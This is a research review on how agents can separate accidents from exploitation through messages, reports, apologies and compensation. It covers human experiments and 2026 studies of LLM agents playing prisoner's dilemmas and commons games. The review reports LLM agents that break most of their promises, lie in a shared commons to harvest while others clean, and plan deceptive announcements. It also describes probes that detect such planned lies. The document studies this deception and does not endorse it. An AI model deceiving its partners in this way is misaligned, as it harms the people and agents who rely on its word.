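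Reports should identify the event and carry the signature of an agent that took part in it. The recipient can then count each event once, check that the two agents really dealt with each other, and lower its trust in a source whose reports turn out to be wrong. The identifier also links any later correction to the original report. An agent that took part in a transaction can still lie about it, so the accused agent should be able to attach its own account and any receipts.

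Honest agents may also withhold true reports. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was deserved, apparently because users feared getting negative feedback in return. If agents are equally cautious, an exploiter can keep a good reputation by threatening to answer every complaint with a false one. A registry can weaken this threat by collecting both agents' reports before publishing either, so that neither agent can base its report on the other's.

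## Can messages separate accidents from exploitation?

An agent can ask its partner why it failed to cooperate, but an honest partner and an exploiter would both answer that it was an accident. Suppose the agent will retaliate in the next round unless it believes this answer. Under the standard payoffs, an honest partner that cooperates in that round gains 3 points from being believed (3 instead of 0). An exploiter that defects again gains 4 (5 instead of 1), so it has more reason to claim an accident.

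### When costless messages can inform

Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds no one and sending it does not itself change anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin argue in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such messages can be useful but do not reliably lead to good outcomes. They propose two tests. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if a speaker who is believed has reason to do what they said.

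Two coding agents that work for the same user can pass the first test. If one overwrote the other's file by accident, it benefits from saying so, because they can then restore the file. If it replaced the file on purpose to fix a bug, it also benefits from saying so, because a false excuse would lead its partner to bring the bug back. When agents' interests overlap only partly, vague messages can still convey useful information. An agent might like to understate a fault slightly. But if it can only report "minor" or "serious", calling a serious fault minor may understate it more than the agent would like, because its partner would then prepare for the wrong problem.

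A promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. In a repeated game it can become self-committing, because a partner that expects cooperation and punishes betrayal makes the promise worth keeping. It still isn't self-signalling, since an exploiter also wants its partner to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about two firms that propose to restrict their output together, but they suspect that such talk helps the firms collude and note that antitrust law discourages it.

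Repetition also lets an agent compare what its partner says with what its partner does. The agent can easily check a promise to cooperate next round once that round is over, but it can't easily check a claim that its partner meant to cooperate last round, because the move doesn't show the intention. Specific excuses are easier to check. If an agent says that it saved a two-hour-old copy over its partner's work, the partner can look at the repository. An exploiter can still prepare such evidence, but that takes more work than writing a false excuse.

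### How people treat excuses

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) tested excuses on 312 people. It used the same basic design as Fudenberg and colleagues, with one move in eight reversed. In half the groups, each player also had to send one of two messages, "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect). The partner saw the message next to the move that took effect, so "I chose A" next to a defection meant the player was claiming it was an accident.

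Most of these claims were false. When cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost, 24% of them were true. When it gave 1.5 times the cost, only 8% were. A short calculation shows why the figures are so low. Let ε be the error rate, c the share of moves in which a player means to cooperate and says so, and ℓ the share in which a player means to defect but claims otherwise. Then

share of excuses that are true = εc / (εc + (1 − ε)ℓ).

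In the group with the higher benefit, honest cooperation (c) was 44% and lying defection (ℓ) about 22%, which implies that 22% of excuses were true, close to the observed figure. At a 1% error rate, honest cooperation would have to be more than 99 times as common as lying defection for most excuses to be true. Excuses therefore become less believable as agents make fewer errors, unless lying also becomes rarer.

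People still gave excuses some weight, but much less when an excuse was repeated. The table shows how often players responded to a defection by cooperating and saying so.

| What the partner had just done | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 2 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defected after a cooperative round and admitted it | 14% | 29% |
| Defected after a cooperative round and claimed an accident | 31% | 52% |
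| Defected and claimed an accident for the second round running | 7% | 16% |

This resembles tit-for-two-tats, and it has the same weakness, because an exploiter can use one excuse every second round.

Messages raised intended cooperation from 33% to 44% of moves when the benefit was twice the cost. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, cooperation went from 25% to 21%, which could be due to chance. In the earlier experiment by Rand and colleagues, cooperation rose sharply even at the lower benefit when people could see their partners' true intentions, so claims about intentions were a poor substitute at that level.

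Players also gained by lying. At the lower benefit, players who always defected and always claimed to have cooperated earned 0.39 points per round, more than any other group, while players who defected openly earned 0.26. At the higher benefit, the liars did about as well as the cooperators, yet only about 6% of players used that strategy. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may find lying unpleasant or may not have learned that it was profitable, but neither reason would necessarily stop an AI agent from lying.

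### Messages between AI agents that make mistakes

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes a similar test with AI agents. The agents all used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, and played 30 rounds with the standard payoffs. Each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The agents knew that unintended moves could happen, but not how often.

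The researchers gave neutral agents no special instructions. They told benevolent agents to value their opponent's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive, but to defend themselves against exploitation. They told deceptive agents to put their own payoff first and allowed them to mislead their opponent. Each of the six possible pairings played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In games with messages, an agent could write one sentence after choosing its move, which its opponent read before the next round.

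The probability that neutral agents returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection was 0.22 with messages (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27) and 0.09 without them (0.05 to 0.14). At those rates, an agent would keep defecting for an average of four or five rounds with messages and eleven without.

Two games between neutral agents illustrate the difference. In the game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. That started a feud in which they took turns retaliating, and by round 20 both were defecting permanently. In the game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them said it was defecting but hoped that "we can both cooperate moving forward", and in round 18 both did. The message told the partner when to start cooperating again, which two feuding agents can't work out from moves alone, but it didn't prove that any of the defections had been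 an accident.

Benevolent agents changed less, intending to cooperate in 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them. Even with kind instructions, they intended to defect in most rounds.

The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. These rates count intended moves. If errors flipped 10% of moves, a partner would see a defection after about 11% of a neutral agent's promises and 77% of a deceptive agent's. Each apparent broken promise would then multiply the odds that the sender is deceptive, rather than neutral, by about 7. An agent that initially thought one partner in ten was deceptive would raise that probability to about 85% after two in a row. These deceptive agents were easier to catch than an exploiter that defects little more often than errors occur, because they lied so often.

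### What half a bit of information means

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured how well a message predicts the sender's next move, beyond what the last moves already reveal. They used mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the next move given the last moves − uncertainty once the message is also known.

The information that messages give about an agent's move is measured in bits. If an agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, messages that always predicted its move would carry one bit. Benevolent agents' messages carried 0.50 bits, neutral agents' 0.49 and deceptive agents' 0.02. For an agent that cooperates half the time, 0.50 bits corresponds to messages that predict its move correctly about 89% of the time, and 0.02 bits to about 58%, little better than chance.

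A low figure doesn't by itself show dishonesty. An agent that always defects and always admits it also scores zero, because its messages add nothing to what its partner could already predict. An agent that always does the opposite of what it says can score a full bit, because its partner can reverse the message. The deceptive agents were uninformative because they promised cooperation almost regardless of what they did, in 89% of the rounds where they defected and 75% of the rounds where they cooperated.

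Lying was unprofitable over a whole game because deceptive agents' partners stopped cooperating, and both sides ended up defecting. The researchers then simulated populations in which better-scoring types spread, repeating the analysis on 2,000 resampled versions of the payoffs. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents could resist the other two types in 26% of versions. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70% of versions.

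It is less clear how much of the improvement came from what the messages said. The prompt for agents without messages also included a sentence saying they couldn't communicate, and small changes in a prompt can have large effects. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) includes a control for the effect of extra text. Four small open-weight models played ten-round games without errors, and messages cut the rate at which agents changed their move between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. Much of this switching was mechanical alternation between the two moves, even in a game where cooperating was always the better choice. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers then replaced the latest message with unrelated text and recalculated how likely the model was to switch. The unrelated text reduced expected switching by 7.4 percentage points, compared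 with 12.9 for the partner's real message. Some of the benefit of messages may therefore come from having any extra text in the prompt.

The content of the messages also mattered. Lorè and colleagues showed four models a message about either mutual benefit or self-interest, after the partner had either cooperated or defected. In all four, the message's effect on how steadily the model played depended on what the partner had just done. Models need this sensitivity to check a partner's words against its actions, but the result doesn't show that they drew the right conclusion.

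### Why a liar does better in a shared commons

In a two-player game, an agent that has caught a liar can stop cooperating with it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a four-player game in which this remedy doesn't work. Each round, every agent either harvests apples or cleans up waste. The harvesters split the apples equally, and cleaners get nothing that round. Waste grows by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so on average two agents must clean to keep it from building up. Too much waste shrinks the harvest for everyone.

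The table gives average payoffs per round for groups in which one agent differed from the other three.

| Group | Lone agent, no messages | Lone agent, messages | Each of the others, no messages | Each of the others, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |
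| 1 benevolent, 3 neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 |

Messages nearly doubled the lone deceiver's payoff among benevolent agents, from 3.76 to 7.13, while the others lost about a third of theirs. Deceptive agents told the group they were cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents responded by cleaning in 71% to 78% of rounds, up from 62% or 63%. At the lower rate, three agents remove about 7.5 units of waste per round, slightly less than the 8 that accumulate. At the higher rate, they remove 8.5 to 9.4, enough to maintain the commons without the deceiver's help. The deceiver also had fewer harvesters to share the apples with.

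Tirapongprasert and colleagues partly blame the public channel, where no particular agent has to call out a liar. But every agent could see what the others had done in earlier rounds, so they had the information to expose the lie. The group lacked a way to act on it, since an agent that stops cleaning in protest reduces the harvest for everyone.

Messages also did some harm in groups without a deceiver. When the agents could talk, total payoffs in the two mixed groups of neutral and benevolent agents fell from 9.19 to 8.67 and from 9.38 to 8.38, because the agents coordinated on more cleaning than necessary and left apples unharvested. The prisoner's dilemma results therefore don't carry over to shared resources such as a common codebase or a computing budget, where an agent often can't withhold its contribution from just one partner.

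### Looking inside the model

If a deceptive agent's messages don't reveal its intent, its internal activity still may. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes text, to separate planned lies from accidents in 1,261 rounds where deceptive agents had pledged cooperation. In the accidents, the agent had meant to cooperate but its move had flipped.

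Each method's score is the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen accident, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.00. A classifier that saw only the facts in the prompt, such as recent moves, scored 0.76, and one that read the messages scored 0.65. A word-count classifier applied to the agents' private reasoning scored 0.50, which suggests that a supervisor looking for telltale words there would have learned nothing.

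The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents. All of them came from one small model with permission to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive through training might represent its intentions differently. The probe also read the model's activity as it declared its move. An agent in an accident was declaring "Cooperate" and a liar was declaring "Defect", so the probe may have detected the choice of word rather than any intention to deceive. A log of the declared moves would have separated every accident from every lie without a probe, because the flips happened after the declarations.

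A signed log would therefore be a simpler remedy for implementation errors, if it records both the action an agent requested and what happened. A probe would help only if the request itself was misleading, for example if an agent submitted code it knew would fail. Even then, only someone with access to the model could run the probe, and a partner in another organisation would have to trust the result.

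### Planned lies and changed minds

An agent may also break its word because it changed its mind, which is neither an accident nor a plan to deceive. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell changed minds from planned lies. In each round, five agents each wrote a private plan stating the move they intended to make and what they would tell the others. They then made public announcements in turn and finally chose their moves. The researchers counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent had written in its plan that it would announce one move and make another, and then did so.

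The experiments covered three models in six games, with 20 trials of ten rounds in each condition. The table covers groups in which all five agents used the same model. It shows how often agents acted against their announcements and, in brackets, what share of those departures they had planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
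| Going to a bar that is fun only if uncrowded | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteering so that others don't have to | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Paying into a shared pot | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| A project limited by the least effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

In 13 of the 17 combinations where agents broke promises, they had planned most of the breaks. But no model was honest or dishonest in every kind of task, so a model's record of keeping promises in one kind is weak evidence of whether it will keep them in another. GPT-5.2 planned hardly any of its breaks in the volunteering game. It usually changed its move after hearing the announcements, which may have been a reasonable response to new information.

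A planned lie isn't always exploitation, either. In the restaurant game, each of five diners orders a cheap or an expensive dish and they split the bill. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. GPT-5.2 agents typically promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they lied in nearly every round while cooperating. An agent that punished every mismatch between words and actions would punish the cooperating Llama agents along with the GPT-5.2 agents.

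Shi and colleagues caution that the models' written plans may not reflect the process that produced the move. The prompt may also have encouraged deception by asking separately what the agent would do and what it would say. In a companion study, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed all mention of deception and strategy and let GPT-5.4 agents talk freely while gathering resources. The researchers still classed 29% of messages as deceptive among agents with fully aligned goals, compared with 22% among competing agents. Aligned agents have little to gain from misleading each other, so a high rate of false statements doesn't necessarily indicate exploitation.

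Agents built on different models can also disagree about what an announcement means. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the restaurant game, it tended to order the cheap dish if they announced that they would. They ordered the expensive dish anyway, and the Llama agent averaged 0.02 points per round against their 2.62. The gap lasted from the first round through all ten. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent earned 0.82 against 2.37. It did worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. But the outcome depended on the mix of agents, and two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 points more than the majority.

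Claude and GPT-5.2 agents had no such misunderstanding. In the first round of their mixed groups, nearly all promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, and their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale. They kept ordering it every round and earned 2 points each, though cooperation would have given them 3.

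## What must happen after a failure for cooperation to resume?

Honest messages alone don't restore cooperation. The agents also have to deal with the failure that ended it. Many agents in the code-migration experiment improvised ways to do this when they made peace. A repair protocol is a sequence of steps that agents agree on beforehand for dealing with a failure, so that neither has to invent them during a dispute or guess how the other will respond.

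### The steps, applied to a missed delivery

Suppose a supplier's agent promises a buyer's agent a cleaned sales file by noon but doesn't deliver it. If one point in the standard payoffs is worth $100, skipping the delivery saves the supplier $200 (T − R = 2) and costs the buyer $300 (R − S = 3), perhaps because the buyer has to get the data elsewhere.

| Step | In the example | What the buyer's agent learns | Evidence so far |
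|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the harm | One agent reports that the noon file is missing | Whether both records show the same failure | Proposals |
| Pause in retaliation | The buyer's agent holds its next order for a day but cancels nothing | Whether the supplier's agent uses the time to investigate | Games with forgiving strategies |
| Account of the cause | An access key expired, and the log shows a failed upload at 11:52 | Which remedy fits | Experiments with people |
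| Acknowledgement | The supplier's agent accepts that it owed the file | Whether they agree on what the deal required | Experiments with people and AI agents |
| Compensation | The supplier pays $300 | Whether the supplier will give up any gain | Models, experiments with people, one study of AI agents |
| Changed practice | The supplier's operator renews keys a week before they expire | Whether the same failure is likely to recur | Mostly proposals |
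| Trial period | The supplier's agent makes twenty small deliveries | Whether the change works | Simulations |
| Return to full cooperation | Orders and checks go back to normal | Nothing new, but the supplier's agent learns that the matter is closed | Proposals |

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately. The full sequence is a proposal.

Notice is most useful when it comes from the agent that is about to fail. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, counts a broken public commitment as abandonment only if the agent gave no public warning, retraction or renegotiation. By that definition, a supplier's agent that writes at 11:55 to renegotiate the deadline hasn't abandoned the agreement, though it may still owe the buyer something. The buyer's agent should confirm that it has read the notice, since agents leave many messages unread. If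 the buyer's agent gives notice instead, it should describe what is missing without accusing anyone, because the file may have arrived and then disappeared. In that case, the supplier's agent can produce a receipt and the dispute ends at the first step.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that doesn't retaliate against a persistent exploiter gets 0 in the next round instead of 1. Real agents often have a third option and can hold back new work without attacking or cancelling anything. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a protocol in which agents can mark a single commitment as violated while unaffected work continues. The pause needs a deadline, because otherwise an exploiter could drag out the investigation indefinitely.

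The account of the failure needs checking. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a proposal for repairing AI-generated workflows, treats a reported disruption as unconfirmed until the system verifies it, then checks the repair plan the same way before anything takes effect. The system can also reverse the effects of completed steps, but only if someone has defined how. The paper gives a closed highway as an example of an event with no ready-made remedy. A missed deadline is similar, because the supplier's agent can still send the file, but not by noon.

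An apology can cover most of the protocol in a few sentences. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, list twelve components of an effective apology, including taking responsibility, explaining the behaviour, promising reform and offering repair. Only one, which they call demonstration, requires the agent to do what it promised. A language model can write the other eleven convincingly whether or not it keeps its promise.

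### Do explanations and admissions help?

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 students went on simulated military missions with a human or robot partner that was supposed to detect explosives. During each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. The partner later explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student heard both explanations, in separate missions, and rated the partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

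| Rating of the partner | Explained as an error | Explained as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.0 → 2.4 → 3.0 | 4.2 → 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 → 3.1 → 3.8 | 4.0 → 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.9 → 3.0 → 3.8 | 4.1 → 3.1 → 3.2 |

The error explanation restored ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity almost to their starting levels. The choice explanation only partly restored the partner's ability rating, and students rated the partner less benevolent after hearing it than just after the explosion. Kox and colleagues found no difference between human and robot partners. The students only gave ratings, though, and could not retaliate or demand anything.

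Apologising can lead to harsher punishment when the offence was clearly deliberate. Fischbacher and Utikal (2013), in *On the acceptance of apologies*, found that after such an offence, people punished an apologiser much more than an offender who stayed silent. They punished apologisers less when the offender's intention was unclear.

These reactions give an agent a reason to lie. Suppose the supplier's agent skipped the delivery because its own user had told it to serve another customer first. If it admits this, the buyer's agent may trust it less than if it blames an expired key. A protocol can weaken this incentive by requiring the same compensation in both cases, since the buyer has lost $300 either way. The cause then matters mainly for deciding what the supplier has to change and how long the trial should last.

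Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) found in *When Talk Is Not Cheap* that the length of the relationship can affect how people respond to an admission. They had 225 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program that the students believed was another participant. The program cooperated for either 5 or 15 rounds and then defected. It told some students that the defection was deliberate and others that the experimenter had taken the wrong card. After several more defections, it apologised and proposed that they return to cooperating. One group also got an open offer, in which the program asked what it would take to win them back.

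In that group, students with a short history of cooperation cooperated in 3.6 of the last five rounds when the program admitted intent and in 2.3 when it denied it. After a long history, students cooperated slightly more after a denial (3.2 rounds against 2.5), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. A new partner's excuse may be harder to believe, so agents that often work with strangers should not count on an unsupported denial.

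### Why compensation can separate error from exploitation

An agent that defects on a cooperating partner and then gives it γ points in compensation earns 5 − γ, instead of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. The agent therefore gains from defecting if γ is less than T − R = 2 and loses if γ is more than 2. The partner ends up with γ points instead of 3, so it recovers its whole loss only if γ is at least R − S = 3.

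The table shows each agent's average payoff per round if its partner always cooperates and accepts the payments. The honest agent defects by error in 10% of rounds.

| Payment for each defection | Honest agent | Exploiter that defects in 30% of rounds | Constant defector | Partner's remaining loss per defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
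| 3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2 | 0 |

With a payment of 3 points, the honest agent gives up 0.1 points per round and the constant defector a full point. (Real accidents can be more expensive. If an upload fails after the agent has done the work, the agent has saved nothing, and its average falls to 2.7.)

Requiring payment for each failure gives an exploiter a reason to cooperate, though it doesn't show whether a particular failure was deliberate. An exploiter that has to pay 3 points for every defection would earn more by cooperating. An honest agent can't stop making errors at will, so it pays for the few it makes. If failures continue at a high rate despite full payment, the agent is more likely to be incompetent than greedy, and the payments have covered its partner's losses.

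An agent's willingness to pay is also some evidence of how long it expects to keep cooperating. If refusing would end cooperation for good, the agent would lose R − P = 2 points in every later round, a total loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Paying 3 points is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least 0.6. An agent that plans to disappear will refuse, but so will an honest one that expects few further dealings. A deposit paid before the work starts would cover both cases.

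Compensation can also grow with the size of the job, unlike the penalty from a single round of withheld cooperation. Defecting on a job ten times the usual size gains 20 points, so a payment of 30 still deters it.

The calculation assumes that the partner notices every defection. If it notices only a share p, the expected charge is pγ, so a charge of 3 points deters defection only if the partner catches more than two thirds of cases. When it catches half, an exploiter that is charged only when caught gains half a point on average from each defection, while an honest agent that reports all its own errors loses a point on each error. The protocol could charge 3 points for failures that an agent reports itself and 5 for those its partner discovers. An exploiter caught half the time would then be charged 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points it gains from defecting.

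If the payment is more than 3 points, an agent earns more when its partner fails than when its partner cooperates, so it has a reason to cause failures. False claims are profitable whatever the size of the payment. With a 3-point payment, for example, a buyer's agent that received the file and denies it would collect 3 points on top of the 3 it has already earned. The protocol therefore needs to require proof of delivery, such as the signed receipts that PeerReview's logs provide, before an agent pays.

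People seem to care less about the exact amount of compensation. In the experiment by Bottom and colleagues, some students got only an apology and an offer to cooperate again. Others were also offered one or two rounds in which the program would let them take the highest payoff at its own expense. Students who got no such offer cooperated in 2.2 of the last five rounds, compared with 3.5 for those offered one round and 3.3 for those offered two. Neither offer covered what the students had lost.

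This fits the calculation. In that game, mutual cooperation earned 3.6 points and exploiting a cooperator earned 4, so each defection gained the program only 0.4. Giving up a single round lost it 3.6 points, several times what it had gained from its first few defections. Even the small offer was therefore enough to make the defection unprofitable, and the students may have taken it as a sign that the program wouldn't defect again.

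The wording of open offers mattered too. When the program asked "What will it take for you to cooperate again?", 26 of 43 students asked for nothing, and they cooperated in only 1.2 of the last five rounds. Bottom and colleagues thought the question put the burden on the victim, so they tried "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" on 40 new students, who cooperated in 3.9 of the last five. On average, these students asked for less than they had lost. An AI agent that bargains for its user might ask for far more, so compensation fixed in advance is safer than an open offer.

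When the evidence shows that a failure was an accident, forgiveness may not require payment. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) found that people generally saw costly apologies as more sincere and forgave more readily after receiving one. But when a description made it plain that the harm was unintentional, people were willing to forgive whether or not the apology was costly. Forgiveness without payment would still leave the buyer in the example $300 short.

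### Why agreements without apology bred revenge

Compensation only works if agents provide it. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (2013), Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated populations in which agents could agree on the terms beforehand. The agents played the donation game, in which cooperating takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 2, so T − R is 1 and R − S is 2. In the simulations, 5% of moves were flipped by accident.

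An agent using their new strategy starts by proposing an agreement to cooperate for as long as the game lasts, and gives up 1 point to do so. If the partner refuses, the two don't play. If one of them defects while the other cooperates, the defector has to apologise by giving up 2 points, and the agreement continues. An agent that won't apologise ends the relationship and owes a penalty of 2.5 points.

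The simulations included three kinds of defector. Some refused every agreement. Some signed, defected and never apologised. Others signed, defected in every round and apologised each time, hoping to gain more by defecting than they lost by apologising. Successful strategies spread, and for 75% of the time every agent in the population used the new apologising strategy. When Han and colleagues removed the agreement and its penalty but kept the apologies, that share fell to 23%, while the strategy of accepting apologies but never making any held 48%.

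Han and colleagues derive the conditions under which the new strategy has the advantage over each kind of defector. With the values above, the apology has to cost more than about 1.08 points to beat the agents that keep apologising, and the penalty has to exceed about 2.15 to beat those that never do. Without any agreement, apology can match the non-apologisers only if cooperation is worth more than six times what it costs. In such games cooperation is easy to sustain anyway, and tit-for-tat would be enough to sustain it.

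An agreement without apology has a different weakness, because one accidental defection can end cooperation for all the remaining rounds. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) first simulated agreements that ended at the first defection, accidental or not. The defector lost 4 points, and the agents then chose whether to cooperate, play tit-for-tat, defect or stop playing for the remaining rounds. The most successful agents proposed agreements, kept them, and defected in every round once an agreement was broken.

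When a single defection ends an agreement permanently, accidents end it quickly. In games of ten rounds on average, an agreement between two honest agents lasts about 8.5 rounds if 1% of moves flip by accident, but only about 3.7 if 10% do. The agents cannot renew the agreement, so a partner that defects once by accident is treated the same as one that joined intending to cheat. The threat of permanent defection was still useful, and cooperation reached about 60%, more than in populations without agreements.

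Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let an agent that defected preserve the agreement by paying for the defection. Once the payment at least matched the cost of cooperating (1 point), agents that apologised for their mistakes and forgave partners that did the same became the most successful type, even when errors flipped 10% of moves. They did best when the payment was between this cost and the penalty for breaking the agreement (4 points). At around 7 points, apologising became too expensive, and agents that took revenge dominated again.

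When apologising agents gave their partners less than 1 point, agents that signed agreements, defected constantly and apologised every time took over, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had sustained without apologies. In another set of simulations, each agent had its own limit on the points it would give when apologising and its own minimum for forgiving. Agents that demanded more than they would give always did badly, because agents like them wouldn't forgive their mistakes.

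The lower limit is the same as in the calculation with the standard payoffs, because the cost of cooperating in the donation game equals T − R. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) uses models of guilt to reach a slightly broader conclusion, that an apology must be costly, hard to fake, or both. Software agents can't rely much on apologies being hard to fake, because an operator can copy any outward sign of remorse.

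*Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* (Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2016) applies the results to autonomous agents. If such agents took revenge after every broken agreement, their users would have to step in constantly. The paper also suggests that agents with good reputations could owe less compensation. This would benefit reliable agents, but an exploiter could build up a good reputation and then defect, so the compensation should never be less than what an agent gains by defecting.

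In all these models, both agents see the same moves and the defector can't escape the penalty. Real agents would need a contract or a mediator to enforce it, and if one agent misperceived a move, an honest agent would face a penalty for something it didn't do.

### Apologies between current AI agents

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether AI agents cooperate after apologizing. The study paired each of four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with a copy of itself and produced 8,640 game records.

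The researchers told the agents how the last round had ended, rather than having them play it. For instance, the agents might learn that one had defected and the other had cooperated. Both agents then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of at most 30 words and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's answers, they chose one more move, and the record ended. In most records, the agents also received an invented earlier round that showed who had apologised then.

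GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time after they had defected and rarely otherwise. When they could see the earlier round, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited, and Gemini 97 points more often. For Claude the gap was 14 points. Mistral apologised 11 points less often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited, when it almost always apologised. Claude sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in a version of the game with a high penalty for cooperating.

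Claude's apologies also depended on whether its partner had apologised before. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised in about 70% of cases if both had apologised in the earlier round, but in 23% if only Claude had. An agent like this could stop trying to repair cooperation because its partner did not return its first apology.

The next table shows how often each agent cooperated after an apology that involved no payment.

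| Model | Apologiser, after exploiting its partner | Partner, after being exploited | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Partner, after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always kept to the spirit of their apologies, but the partners they had exploited often retaliated anyway. After mutual defection, when neither side had a one-sided grievance, both almost always returned to cooperation.

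After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated less often when it didn't apologise (41%) than when it did, so its apologies helped predict whether it would cooperate. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49%) than when it didn't (94%). The reasons agents gave were no more reliable than their apologies. When agents that had exploited their partner said they wanted to repair trust, mutual cooperation followed in about 74% of Claude's cases and 23% of Mistral's.

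In a second experiment, with 480 of the records, an apologising agent could take over some of its partner's penalty points. Agents offered to do so only after rounds in which they themselves had defected. The table covers the 30 cases per model in which an agent had exploited its partner.

| Model | Cases with a payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment | Both cooperated after an apology without payment |
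|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one such case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No such cases |

In two of the game's three versions, exploiting a cooperator saved an agent 2 penalty points and added 8 to its partner's penalty. In the third, it saved the agent 5 and added 5 to its partner's. An average payment was therefore larger than the exploiter's gain in the first two versions, but too small to fully compensate the partner. One Gemini agent explained its payment of 5 points as sharing the 10-point penalty equally. An equal split fully compensates the victim in the third version, but in the other two it leaves the victim 3 points worse off than cooperation would have.

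Gemini's results look like the best evidence that payment helps, but they don't show that payment caused its partners to cooperate. Gemini cooperated in all 30 cases, and its partner always reciprocated when Gemini had paid but seldom when it hadn't. However, the agents chose when to pay. If Gemini paid mostly in one version of the game, and its partners were more cooperative in that version anyway, the same pattern would appear even if payment had no effect. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore describe all their results as associations.

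GPT-5.5's perfect record is even weaker evidence about the effect of payment, because its agents seldom retaliated. In the second experiment, after one agent exploited the other, the exploited agent defected in 2 of 60 cases for GPT-5.5, 28 for Claude, 39 for Gemini and 59 for Mistral. Mistral's agents paid every time but almost never got cooperation back, so a payment may achieve little if the recipient is set on retaliation.

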